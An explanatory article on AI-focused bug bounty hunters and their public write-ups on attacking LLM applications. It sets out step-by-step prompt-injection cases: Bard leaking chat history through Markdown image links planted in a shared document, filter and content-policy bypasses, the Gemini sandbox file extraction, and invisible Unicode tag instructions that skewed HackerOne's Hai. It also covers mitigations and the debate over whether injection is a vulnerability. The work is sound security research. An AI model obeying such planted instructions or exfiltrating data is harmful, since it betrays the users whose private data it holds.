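# HackerOne's AI-specialist hackers and their public writing on attacking LLM applications

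## Bug bounties and the hackers who write about AI

A bug bounty program is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems under stated rules. HackerOne, a San Francisco company, hosts such programs for other organisations. Between July 2025 and June 2026, hackers filed 92,194 valid reports on its platform and earned $89.1 million, according to HackerOne (2026). Some of these hackers now specialise in applications built on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A few publish detailed accounts of how they attack these applications. The most prolific is Joseph Thacker, who hacks under the name rez0.

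Bounty rules decide a good deal of what these hackers may publish, and when.

### The path of a report

Each program publishes a policy that defines its scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw it accepts reports about. A hacker who finds a flaw in scope files a private report with steps to reproduce it, or a working demonstration, and explains what damage an attacker could do. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* advises hackers to state that damage explicitly. This matters more than usual for AI products, because almost anyone can get a chatbot to produce something odd, and the harm is often far from obvious.

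The report then goes through triage, a first check of whether it is valid, new and serious. HackerOne's analysts do this for programs that buy the service, and other programs use their own staff. One analyst explains in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side* that the triage team removes invalid and repeated reports and passes the rest to the program, which does its own review. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, for instance, the software company's engineers review HackerOne's validation, score the severity and only then mark the report "Triaged". On HackerOne, this label means that the first check is over and that a real, still exploitable flaw is waiting for a fix.

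In one guide, HackerOne lists two to four business days for triage, another four to ten days for the program's review, and about two weeks from submission to payment, though it calls these values placeholders. In the same guide, payment comes after the fix, which would usually mean a longer wait, since the average report took 62 days to resolve in HackerOne's 2026 data. The program decides whether to pay and how much.

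A report can also close without a fix. Each outcome changes the hacker's reputation, a running score on the platform, as HackerOne's *Report States* sets out:

| Closing state | Meaning | Effect on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The program has fixed the flaw | +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action, often because the flaw is out of scope or the program accepts the risk | None |
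| Duplicate | Someone else reported the flaw earlier, or the program already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5, depending on how the original report closed |
| Not applicable | The report shows no valid, reproducible flaw | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no real vulnerability, or is abusive or incomprehensible | −10 |

Duplicate reports usually earn nothing. A program may close several reports as duplicates, even if they describe different harms, when they share a root cause and a single fix would resolve them all. If two hackers steal different data through the same weakness in a chatbot, the program may pay only one of them. A hacker who disagrees with a decision can ask for an update on the report and request mediation if there is no reply after five business days.

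Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, which the company revised on 27 July 2026, a report stays private at least until it closes, and it may never be published. By default, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days of a request if neither side objects, while a report that closed in any other state needs the consent of both. Programs can instead require their own approval for every disclosure. If such a program ignores a request for 180 days, despite a reminder at least every 30 days, the hacker may publish unless the program's policy forbids it. Programs can also disable disclosure completely, even for reports they rejected. Private programs, which hackers join by invitation, require secrecy from the start, and HackerOne advises anyone who intends to publish to avoid them.

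Public write-ups therefore overrepresent flaws that a company has fixed and is willing to discuss. Rejected reports and work for private programs are much less likely to appear.

### The parts of an LLM application

An LLM takes in a sequence of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and predicts what should follow. An LLM application is ordinary software that assembles this sequence and uses the model's output. In an email assistant, for example, the developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the assistant's job and limits. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software fetches the messages and adds them to the sequence as retrieved content. To do more than write, the model produces a tool call, a structured request for the software to do something, such as search a calendar or send a reply. The software adds the tool's result to the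 sequence, and the model continues from there. Finally, the application renders the output, often by turning a simple notation called Markdown into formatted text with links and images.

The model receives all of this material in a single sequence, with a stranger's email alongside the developer's rules. Developers put markers around the system prompt and the user's turn, and they train models to give the system prompt priority. But that priority is a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism enforces it. If the email reads enough like an instruction, the model may act on it.

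In *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*, a post on HackerOne's site, Singh compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up as part of a database command. The comparison explains the attack well but is misleading about how to fix it. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Current LLMs offer no equivalent separation. The defences Singh lists, such as input filtering, guardrails and access control, can make an attack less likely or less harmful, but they don't stop LLMs from mixing instructions and data.

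Prompt injection occurs when an LLM treats untrusted text, images or audio as instructions. Singh gives the example of a summarising tool on a news website that puts outside text straight into its prompt. The tool may follow an instruction hidden in that text instead of summarising it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in content the model fetches, such as an email, document or web page. Thacker, whom Singh quotes, describes an attacker emailing instructions to an assistant that reads and answers mail. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer forbids, for example by asking for bomb-making instructions in the form of a scene from a novel.

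Like many writers, Singh treats jailbreaking as another name for direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the prompt personally. Asking who is harmed helps distinguish the terms. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets it to break the developer's rules. With indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim and may only have asked for a summary.

An attack on Bard, the Google assistant now called Gemini, shows how the parts combine. In September 2023 Google connected Bard to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. Within 24 hours Thacker, Johann Rehberger and Kai Greshake had demonstrated that instructions in a shared document could make Bard write an image link with the user's private data encoded in the address. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker. This technique is called markdown image exfiltration, a form of data exfiltration, which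 means moving private data to a place the attacker controls. The attack needed retrieved content that contained the instructions, access to private data, and rendered output that could send the data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped it, even if the model still followed the injected instructions.

### HackerOne's figures on AI reports

Valid reports of AI vulnerabilities on HackerOne grew 222 percent in two years, according to the company's 2026 report. Chief executive Kara Sprague said in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that the number of programs with AI in scope had doubled over the same period.

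Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the ones from a year earlier. In October 2025 HackerOne (2025) announced that 1,121 programs had AI in scope, a rise of 270 percent in a year. That implies about 300 programs in 2024, and doubling 300 gives 600, far below the 2025 figure. It is likelier that HackerOne changed what it counted than that hundreds of companies withdrew their AI products from testing. The press release mentioned only programs with AI in scope, but Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, writes that the 1,121 programs either had AI in scope or had received a valid AI report.

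The report counts present a similar problem. HackerOne put the growth in valid AI reports at 210 percent for 2025 alone, which would leave only about 4 percent for the following year if both editions counted the same things. They may not have, since they break AI reports down under partly different headings. System prompt leakage (up 557 percent) and misinformation (up 455 percent) are prominent in the newer edition. It seems safe to say that AI reports have roughly tripled since 2024, but their growth since mid-2025 is unclear.

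"AI vulnerability" is a broader category than the attacks Thacker and his colleagues write about. In HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), 65 percent of the AI reports concerned security, such as prompt injection or exposed endpoints, and 35 percent concerned safety, which covers misuse and unreliable output. Total rewards for AI reports rose 339 percent that year, faster than the number of reports, so the average reward per report rose roughly 40 percent. The share of surveyed researchers who test AI products rose from 9 to 19 percent.

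### The writers

Thacker works full time as a bug bounty hunter and tester of AI systems. By his own count, he has submitted more than 1,400 vulnerabilities across HackerOne and Bugcrowd, a rival platform. He sits on HackerOne's Hacker Advisory Board and has won team awards at its live hacking events, invitation-only contests where hackers test one company's products for bounties. In an early interview for HackerOne's *Hacker AFK* series, he compared bug hunting to rolling dice, since luck matters a lot but a hacker controls the number of rolls.

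Thacker's blog is the main written source, and an email newsletter announces new posts. His *All things AI* lists 36 posts from September 2022 to February 2026. The first is about making AI art. By April 2023 he was explaining prompt injection and its mitigations. That October he complained that AI security had "serious terminology issues", and he returned to the complaint in November 2025 with a post arguing that prompt injection is not a vulnerability. Most of the posts are from 2023 and 2024. Only seven are from 2025, when he also published a long guide to testing AI applications.

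Thacker has commercial interests in the field. He sells AI security assessments and penetration testing, and he advises Ethiack, a security-testing company whose co-founder André Baptista promotes hackbots (AI agents that search for security flaws with little human direction). He also advises Caido, which makes a tool for inspecting and altering web traffic, and formerly advised SPLX, an AI security company that has since been sold. He recommends some of these products in his writing, though his commercial interest does not make the advice wrong.

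Justin Gardner, known as Rhynorater, is Thacker's most regular partner. According to his *Hacker AFK* interview with HackerOne, he took up bug bounties after a hacker named Tommy DeVoss spoke to his college security club in 2017, and he has served as a HackerOne ambassador in both Japan and the United States. He teaches his students to work out what people should and should not be able to do in an application, pick technically feasible attacks against it, and test whether they succeed. This method predates his AI work and carries over to it easily.

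Gardner started the *Critical Thinking* podcast in January 2023 because he wanted a technical show about bug bounties to listen to. He chose his first co-host, Joel Margolis (known as teknogeek), partly for his experience defending systems as a security engineer at companies including Uber and Tinder. The fifth episode already had AI security in its title, according to Podm8's *Critical Thinking* page. Thacker later became a co-host, and by January 2026 he and Gardner were presenting the show with Brandyn Murtagh, according to Podstatus' *Critical Thinking* (2026) entry. In 2025 the podcast ran a series on hacking AI. Some of the show's material, including unredacted bug reports, is available only to paying subscribers.

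The hosts have ties to HackerOne but have still raised awkward subjects on the show. In February 2026, Gardner and Thacker questioned Alex Rice, HackerOne's founder and chief technology officer, about the use of hackers' data for AI and about falling bounties, according to the episode notes on MyPodcastData.

Roni Carta, known as Lupin, wrote up the group's best-known team efforts on the site of his research company, Lupin & Holmes, which has since become Depi, according to a profile on longform.social. Miller's HackerOne profile of him, *Roni Carta*, describes a weak student who learned through bug bounty platforms instead of in a classroom. Another of Thacker's collaborators publishes as xssdoctor. Rehberger was a partner in the Bard work, and Thacker debates with Daniel Miessler, a security blogger with a popular newsletter.

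Much of the group's AI work went to Google and not through HackerOne. In *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*, Carta (2024) describes working with Thacker and Gardner on Google's "LLM bugSWAT", a live hacking event, during a trip that began in Las Vegas in 2023 and continued in Tokyo and France. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) recounts their later return to Las Vegas, where they won the Most Valuable Hacker award. Carta was also a guest on a Critical Thinking episode from the same period, *We Won Google's AI Hacking Event in Tokyo*. Thacker, Rehberger and Greshake sent the Bard flaw to Google's own bug bounty program on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix about a month later. HackerOne's publication rules did not govern that report, although HackerOne features the case on its site in a post that ends by offering the company's services.

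## Early published attacks and the testing guide, 2023 to spring 2025

### The attack on Bard

Once Google connected Bard to Gmail, Drive and Docs, the assistant would read text written by strangers, and Rehberger expected it to follow instructions in some of that text. *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a quick test. He asked Bard to summarise some of his older YouTube videos, in which he had planted instructions, and Bard followed them. It also followed instructions planted in a Google Doc, which was more worrying because an attacker can share a document with people who never asked for it.

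The finished attack worked like this:

1. The attacker shares a document that poses as a notice from a legal department. It tells the reader to print the opening words of the conversation inside an image address.
2. The victim, who has already been chatting with Bard, asks about the document or runs a search that brings it up. Its text joins the chat history in the model's input.
3. Bard obeys and writes a Markdown image link, with the first 20 words of the conversation added to the address.
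4. Bard's web page turns the link into an image, and the victim's browser requests the address at once, without a click.
5. A program at that address records the words.

Rehberger needed ten tries to get the wording right. Unlike other chatbots, Bard needed worked examples showing where the words should go.

Step 4 had to get past Bard's content security policy, a list that tells the browser where a page may load material from. The policy allowed images almost exclusively from Google's own domains. Rehberger got around it with Google Apps Script, a service that lets anyone write a small program and run it at a Google address. His script copied whatever arrived in the image address into a Google Doc that he could read. The browser enforced the policy correctly, but the policy trusted whole domains on which Google lets the public run code.

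The demonstrated attack stole chat history, not the victim's files, but a chat with an assistant that summarises email can contain a lot of private information.

When Rehberger asked for an update on 19 October 2023, ahead of a conference talk, Google confirmed that it had fixed the flaw and let him show the demonstration. It was unclear what Google had changed, but Rehberger saw that the policy was the same and that images still loaded, so he guessed that Google now filtered data out of image addresses. If he was right, the fix stopped data from leaking through image addresses but did not prevent the injection itself.

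Google's research assistant NotebookLM had a similar weakness. According to Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024), Google deployed a fix only after Rehberger went public, 132 days after his report. He had recommended that NotebookLM stop rendering images and clickable links that point to arbitrary domains. By June 2025 Google had adopted such a rule for Gemini, which no longer displays images from external addresses, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*. That rule helps against the 2023 attack only if Google treats programs that outsiders host on its domains as external.

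Other companies have since made the same mistake with Google's domains. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, traces a leak in the Superhuman email app to a policy that allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and stores data sent in a web address, so an attacker's form could collect the victim's mail. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes an attack on OpenAI's Codex, reported in April 2026, that also used an image link to send emails to a Google Form. Superhuman and OpenAI fixed their products.

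### What earned $50,000 at Google's event

Carta and Gardner independently found nearly the same weakness in Bard. They were in Japan at the time and still competing in LLM bugSWAT, whose deadline Google had moved to the end of September 2023. Thacker messaged them 20 minutes after Google announced Bard's extensions.

Their version targeted Gmail. Carta's 2024 post describes a prompt that told Bard to copy the user's latest email into an image address. Gardner noticed that the content security policy allowed a domain on which Google Cloud customers run their own servers, so he set one up there. Bard then refused every request that named the domain. The pair got around this by using a redirect on Google's main site and disguising part of the server's name in a way that the filter missed but the browser could still process. In Carta's account, the user types the prompt, so an attacker would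 also need a way to plant it, such as Rehberger's shared document.

The other three flaws Carta describes could have turned up in software with no AI in it:

| Flaw | Dependence on the model | Reward Carta reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bard sends a user's email out in an image address | Essential: the model finds the email and writes the link | $20,000, plus a $1,337 bonus |
| Bard describes another user's uploaded picture | Slight: the model reads out a picture that the server should have withheld | Not stated |
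| Repeated signatures slow down Google Cloud's console | None | $1,000, plus a $5,000 bonus |
| A signing key sits in Google's source code | None | $1,000 |

The picture flaw was an access-control flaw, meaning Bard failed to check whether a user was allowed to see the data they requested. Bard's image feature stored each upload under a path. Thacker replaced the path in his own request with one from a second account, and Bard described the second account's picture. Bard could also read text in images, so the flaw would have exposed the contents of a screenshot of a bank statement, for example. The severity of the flaw depends heavily on how an attacker could learn a stranger's path, which Carta doesn't explain.

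The slowdown came from the way Google protected requests to its cloud console. Each request carried a signature to show that nobody had altered it, but the signature did not cover other signatures, so the team could add as many copies of it as they liked. The server answered in under a second with ten copies but took 109 seconds with a million, which the team tried only after Google gave permission. Carta thought the flaw was unlikely to take Google's systems down.

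When Thacker asked whether the team could forge a signature, a Google engineer looked at the code and found that the secret key was a readable sentence written into the program. Google's engineers argued in front of the hackers about whether a question deserved a bounty, then paid one.

The rewards Carta itemises total $28,337, and the Gmail attack accounts for three quarters of that. He does not break down the rest of the $50,000. The event brought in 35 reports and paid more than $87,000, according to Google's *Vulnerability Reward Program* (2024), so these three hackers, who took the first three places, earned more than half the money.

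Ordinary AI reports paid far less. Google (2025) counted more than 150 reports and $55,000 in rewards in the first year of its regular AI bounties, or about $370 a report, compared with roughly $2,500 at the event. Google had picked fewer than 20 hackers for the event, and its engineers sat with them in Las Vegas and checked their ideas against the source code. Few bug hunters get that kind of help, so the $50,000 is a poor indication of what hackers normally earn from testing AI products.

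### Inside Gemini's code sandbox

At the 2024 event in Las Vegas, Google gave the hackers early access to a version of Gemini that could run Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code away from Google's systems. Google offered $100,000 for escaping it. Carta and Gardner followed a Google security engineer's suggestion and searched inside the sandbox for anything that should not have been there.

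Gemini's interface let users replace the generated code with their own, so the hackers could do this without tricking the model. Carta recounts in his March 2025 post that they listed the sandbox's files and found a 579-megabyte program. The sandbox had no network connection, so they printed the program to the screen as text, in pieces, and reassembled it on their own computer.

It contained Python source code from Google's internal repository, including code that connected Gemini to services such as Google Flights. Google later explained that its security team had approved this code for public exposure before launch, so it was not the major leak it had appeared to be. The confidential material was a set of definition files, which describe how Google's systems structure the data they exchange. Some listed Google's categories for user data, and others concerned credentials and permissions.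 They held no user data, but they showed outsiders part of Google's internal design. An automated step in Google's build process had added them to the program unnecessarily.

The post's title refers to leaked source code, which was the less sensitive part of the find. The root cause was a packaging error.

One further idea did depend on the model. Gemini planned its work in stages and started a more privileged sandbox when it needed Google's other services. The team tried to inject instructions into the planning stage and sometimes reached what seemed to be this second sandbox. They hoped to use it to read files on Google's internal systems, but Google's review found that the function they wanted could not be reached from there. The team won the event's Most Valuable Hacker award for the sandbox work. Carta doesn't say how much the bounty was. According to the notes to Critical Thinking,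 the group had won again by May 2025, at Google's AI event in Tokyo, where Ciarán Cotter (monke) was among the winners.

### Invisible text and HackerOne's assistant

A careful victim might have spotted the strange instructions in Rehberger's document. In January 2024 the researcher Riley Goodside publicised a way to hide such instructions using Unicode "tag" characters, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of these characters that duplicates the basic English letters, digits and punctuation. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) calls this block "a ghost echo" of the older character set.

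These characters are normally invisible on screen, but they survive copying and pasting. An LLM processes the numbers that encode the characters, not their appearance. Each tag character's number differs from that of its visible counterpart by a fixed amount, a pattern that a model can learn to decode. A model can therefore read a sentence written in tag characters that a person can't see.

On 13 February 2024 Hazem Elsayed, known as hacktus, and Thacker reported that invisible instructions worked on Hai, HackerOne's own AI assistant, which helps people assess vulnerability reports. They hid the instructions in a sample report about an ordinary website flaw. When someone asked Hai how severe the flaw was, it rated it critical and recommended a top bounty, according to Croft's *Silent Characters, Loud Breaks*. Matthews (2024) notes in *Discovering an Invisible Prompt Injection in HackerOne’s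 GenAI* that the flaw would typically count as medium. The hidden text also told Hai to defend the reporter, and Hai eventually suggested legal action against HackerOne.

The attack changed only Hai's advice. Someone at the company would still have had to believe the rating and approve the payment, which may explain the modest $2,500 bounty for the pair. Croft reports that HackerOne began removing tag characters before text reached Hai and added instructions to its prompt, and a retest confirmed the fix. Croft's account of the attack agrees with Matthews's, though neither writer is neutral. Matthews works for Elsayed's employer, and Croft was promoting a contest that Thacker helped design.

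Matthews's company proposed a broader filter that would remove every character outside basic English text. That would also delete accented letters and whole scripts such as Arabic and Chinese, a serious problem for an assistant that HackerOne advertises as multilingual. Removing only the tag characters would leave almost all legitimate text intact, because ordinary text rarely contains them.

HackerOne's fix protected only Hai. In August 2025 Rehberger found that the latest Gemini models still followed invisible instructions, more than a year after Google first heard of the problem. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* argues that every application built on Gemini inherited the weakness. Developers could still filter out the invisible characters in their own applications, as HackerOne had.

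Thacker kept experimenting with the technique. In *Everything you need to know about Hackbots (and a little something extra)*, he describes a web tool he built to reveal hidden tags and invites readers of his newsletter to try it on his HackerOne username.

### Thacker's testing method

Thacker published his guide to hacking AI applications in February 2025, a few weeks after he became a full-time bug hunter. Under the name rez0, he had already taught a shorter version in *The Promptfather* while working at a software security company. He told hackers to find untrusted inputs, find functions worth abusing, try injections, and then look for ordinary web flaws. The 2025 guide keeps that approach and adds many more examples, several from his own and friends' reports.

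Thacker advises testers to start by extracting the system prompt if they can, because it often reveals what the application can do. He then advises them to list every outside source the model reads, such as websites, emails, images or a company's document store, and check which ones an attacker could change. For Bard, this step would have identified shared documents.

Next the tester looks for ways to get data out of the application. If it displays Markdown images, it may be open to the attack that worked on Bard. If it displays only links, the victim has to click one. Some chat platforms fetch a preview of any link in a message, so no click is needed. A tool that sends email can also carry data out. The guide's second step covers only data theft, whereas *The Promptfather* also told testers to list actions that change something, such as editing a user's records. The older checklist is better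 here, since an injection can do damage without sending any data out.

The third step treats the model as a new route to old flaws. Thacker gives examples of how this happens:

- A chatbot looks up records with its own broad permissions, and a user asks for somebody else's. The developer needs to check the user's permissions on every lookup.
- A browsing tool fetches an address inside the company's network that the attacker could not reach directly. Blocking internal addresses closes this route.
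- The model writes a piece of script, and the web page runs it in another user's browser. The page should treat the model's output as untrusted text.

In each case the developer can fix the problem in ordinary software, without making the model harder to fool. Thacker adds a fourth step for problems more specific to AI, such as instructions hidden in images or audio, and internal documents that a company has mistakenly let its public chatbot search.

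Thacker judges how much an injection matters by the likelihood that untrusted data reaches the model and the impact if it does. He rates a chatbot without tools very low on both, because a user would have to paste in malicious text, perhaps with invisible characters, and the worst result would be a misleading answer. For an application that reads server logs and opens tickets for the errors it finds, he rates the likelihood as low, because an attacker must trigger an error that contains the instructions, but the impact as high, because the model can create tickets inside the company.

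A low rating seems too generous for the log reader. Servers often log text that visitors send them, so an attacker may need little more than a deliberately malformed request. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a real attack like this, in which instructions planted in logs reached Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. Google has fixed the flaw. The scales are still useful for judging a new feature. Browsing raises the likelihood of an injection, and displaying images raises its impact. Bard's extensions raised both, since they exposed the model to strangers' documents and gave it private data to leak.

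### Which mitigations limit the damage

Thacker says nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, and lists ways to reduce the risk. Several only change or screen what the model reads. Developers can add warnings to the system prompt, remove known malicious phrases, train a classifier to spot attacks, or slightly blur images to destroy hidden instructions. He admits removing phrases is among the weakest options, because a model will often understand a reworded or incomplete attack. Carta and Gardner's disguised domain name got past a filter of this kind. Tag characters are an exception, because a filter can remove the whole block without guessing what the text means.

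Other measures limit what the model can do after an injection succeeds. Thacker recommends giving it no more access than the user has, and calls this low-hanging fruit. This would stop a chatbot from fetching another customer's records, but it would not have stopped the attack on Bard, which used the victim's own permissions to read the victim's data. He also suggests restricting chains of actions, limiting the number of tools the model can use in one turn, and asking the user to confirm before it acts. These would help against an email that tells an assistant to forward the inbox, but a confirmation step may miss an image link because the application treats the link as part of the answer.

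The guide's list of mitigations leaves out the most direct defence against the Bard attack, which is to stop displaying images from untrusted addresses. Thacker does say elsewhere that developers are responsible for preventing this kind of leak, but a reader who went straight to the mitigations could easily miss that.

He also suggests choosing a model that resists injection, and names the Cygnet models from Gray Swan, the company behind Croft's article. He wrote that nobody had ever jailbroken some of them, but that they also refuse more often. That was his view in February 2025, and it doesn't show which models are robust now.

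Thacker ranks continual testing above every other measure on the list, and offers his own services for it. Testing is the only way to learn whether the other measures work, but somebody still has to fix the problems it finds. Models also give different answers to the same prompt, so an attack that fails once may succeed on a later try.

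## Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability, and which reports get paid

### Who has to fix what

A company will rarely pay for a report about something it cannot fix. Thacker's guide deals with this by borrowing an idea from cloud computing, where the firm that runs the servers and the customers who build on them are responsible for different parts of security. For AI applications, he divides the work among three parties:

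- The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and is responsible for its basic behaviour.
- The application developer is responsible for everything built around the model, including permissions, tools, stored data and the way the product handles the model's output.
- The user has few duties beyond sensible use and, at work, following the employer's rules.

The model provider and the application developer share responsibility for resisting prompt injection. The provider can train the model to resist it, and the developer can filter the input and limit what the model can access.

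Thacker regards a jailbreak as a flaw in the model. If a shop builds its chatbot on another company's model and a customer gets it to write something obscene, the shop can add a filter but cannot retrain the model. He therefore warns that bounty programs usually reject jailbreaks they haven't asked for, and he suggests submitting them to the safety challenges that model providers run.

This explains less about companies that make both the model and the product. Anthropic could retrain its Claude models, yet the rules of its public HackerOne program, dated 7 May 2026, put jailbreaks out of scope and give a separate email address for reporting them. OpenAI (2026) also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, though it periodically runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks.

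In his February 2025 guide, Thacker described prompt injection as sometimes a vulnerability in itself and sometimes just a way to deliver an older kind of web attack. One of his examples was a web page with instructions for a browsing assistant to misuse another of its tools. He labelled the flaw "prompt injection" and wrote that it had no fix.

### Three bugs in an email assistant

In November 2025, Thacker wrote in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that he had changed his mind. He qualifies the title in the first lines, saying that injection can be a vulnerability but is almost never the root cause. He estimates that in about 95 percent of cases it only delivers the attack, and the real flaw is what the application lets the model do next. He gives no count to support the figure, so it is best read as "nearly always".

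His example is an assistant that lets users chat with their email. Anyone can send the user a message, so an attacker sends one with a note addressed to the AI. The note asks for something extra the next time the assistant summarises the inbox, and asks it to include a recent login code. When the user later requests a summary, the assistant obeys. The damage depends on what the application allows:

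| Bug | What the assistant does | Thacker's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Image loading | Writes an image link containing the summary, which the user's browser loads | Ask the user before loading outside content, or allow images only from a few trusted domains |
| Outgoing email | Emails the summary to the attacker | Ask the user to approve every outgoing message |
| Web requests | Visits the attacker's address with the summary attached | Remove web access, ask the user first, or visit only addresses the user supplied |

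Each fix blocks only one of the three routes, so an assistant that no longer loads images can still email the summary to the attacker. Thacker also recommends a system prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in outside content, but he expects attackers to get past it. The image fix also requires choosing trusted domains carefully, since Bard's included some where anyone could run code.

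Thacker makes an exception for applications in which the model's judgement is the product. Suppose an AI analyst reads security logs and raises alerts, and an attacker plants an instruction in the logs to ignore a break-in. No data leaves and the model calls no tool, so the developer has no action to block. A person could check every event, but then the AI analyst would be pointless. Thacker concludes that developers can only make this attack harder and accept the remaining risk. He therefore thinks prompt injection should count as a vulnerability on its own in these applications.

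He overstates slightly when he writes that no architectural control could prevent missed threats. A conventional detector could run beside the model and raise alerts the model cannot cancel, although it would miss anything its rules did not cover.

The exception may also be wider than 5 percent suggests. Hidden text caused Hai, HackerOne's assistant, to rate a medium-severity flaw as critical, and the only harm was bad advice. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives another example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, where a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV and the recruiter's AI approves the CV. Blocking images or outgoing email would not help in either case.

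### Miessler's reply

Miessler, one of the friends who had been arguing with Thacker about this, replied the next day in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (Miessler, 2025). He starts with the strongest version of Thacker's view, which compares prompt injection to a hose that someone uses to pump poisoned water into a garden. The hose only delivers the poison, and the vulnerability is that poison can kill the plants.

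He rejects the view because he thinks defenders have to consider everything that adds to a system's risk. He compares an AI application to the Pope, who has to walk among thousands of people. An attacker might use poison or a gun, and the Pope's frailty may make things worse, but being so close to a crowd is already a vulnerability, which the Pope accepts because his mission requires it. An AI application similarly has to take in human language, which may contain harmful commands. The risk remains even if the application's owner decides that the product is worth it.

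Miessler argues that people stop looking for alternatives when they treat closeness as just part of the Pope's job and see the real vulnerability as poor screening or a lack of bulletproof glass. If the Pope's staff see the closeness itself as a problem, they may consider a hologram or a body double. Likewise, developers who see the mixing of instructions and data as a flaw may look for ways to sign genuine instructions, or for hardware that keeps the two apart. The LLM is only one component of the application, and a different design might meet the same goal without this weakness.

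Miessler also argues that prompt injection belongs in the same class as SQL injection, because both involve treating data as commands, as when an LLM follows instructions in an email. Everyone in security calls SQL injection a vulnerability, and he cites its entry, number 89, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue.

This is a serious challenge to Thacker. Developers can reduce the harm from SQL injection by limiting what the database account may read. But if an attacker used SQL injection to steal customer records, few people would call the account's broad permissions the root cause and the injection only the means of delivery.

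### How well the arguments hold up

The CWE entry is weaker evidence than Miessler suggests, because CWE catalogues weaknesses rather than vulnerabilities. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, defines a weakness in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities. It defines a vulnerability as a specific instance of one or more weaknesses, in a specific product, that an attacker can exploit to cause harm. By these definitions, mixing instructions and data is a weakness, and an email assistant that leaks its user's mail has a vulnerability.

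Prompt injection had been in the catalogue since November 2024, a year before the debate. MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers prompts built in a way that keeps the LLM from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's directions. But MITRE calls "prompt injection" an "attack-oriented term", which is close to Thacker's usage, and notes that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause.

Companies do record such flaws as vulnerabilities in particular products. CIRCL, a Luxembourg security centre, lists 29 records that cite CWE-1427, the newest from November 2026. An October 2026 record in the GCVE database describes a GitLab flaw that let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and potentially make it run commands in other users' names. According to the record, the flaw was in how GitLab's software assembled the conversation, and GitLab has fixed it. So even by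 Thacker's standard, injection itself can be the root cause when an application puts untrusted text where its own instructions belong.

Injection can also be easy to stop when an application needs only a narrow kind of input. MITRE gives the example of a chatbot that compares two catalogue entries. An attacker can add instructions after an entry's number, but the developer can reject anything that isn't a number in the right format. A developer can't do this for email, because an email may legitimately contain almost any text.

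Prompt injection differs from SQL injection because LLMs lack the separation between instructions and data that protects databases. Miessler acknowledges this in a note and considers prompt injection the worse problem for that reason. David C calls the comparison dangerous because developers may expect a fix like the one for SQL injection, and there may never be one. He prefers to treat an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own. Like Miessler, he calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability. He advises using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, which is closer to Thacker's advice.

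Miessler is right that a flaw with no fix is still a flaw, but the lack of a fix affects what counts as the root cause, the flaw whose repair removes the harm. A model that reliably ignored instructions in emails would fix all three of Thacker's bugs at once. Since no such model exists, the developer has to block each route separately. MITRE uses the term "composite" for cases where several weaknesses must be present together and removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. The email assistant fits this description well. Thacker calls the part of the composite that a developer can repair today the root cause, and a breakthrough in model design would change which part that is.

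Thacker's fixes rely too heavily on the user's approval. He suggests asking for it in all three bugs, and for outgoing email he offers no other fix. People who see many such requests may approve them without reading. A confirmation can also come too late. Willison describes how Rehberger got around the confirmations in Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a browser. Operator asked before submitting a form, so Rehberger directed it to a page that sent off text as the agent typed. The page received the user's private email address before Operator would have asked for confirmation.

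David C repeats a rule that needs no approval, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not send mail or look at the user's other messages. This would stop all three bugs but make it hard to summarise an inbox of messages from different people.

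### Which AI reports qualify

The two friends agree about bounty reports. Miessler writes that many hunters submit prompt injection without explaining how anyone could exploit it, which causes trouble for triage teams. He thinks a report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because bounty programs exist to address specific problems, while a company's security team has to consider its overall risk. GitHub's *Raising the bar* likewise asks hackers to explain what an attacker can achieve.

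Google's rules follow the same principle. The AI bug bounty program it launched in October 2025 excludes injections that only affect the model's content, but pays for those that cause other harm. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as excluded. But according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an injection that emails a summary of the victim's mail to the attacker, which is almost exactly Thacker's second bug. In its main products, Google offered up to $20,000 for changes to a victim's account or data and up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data.

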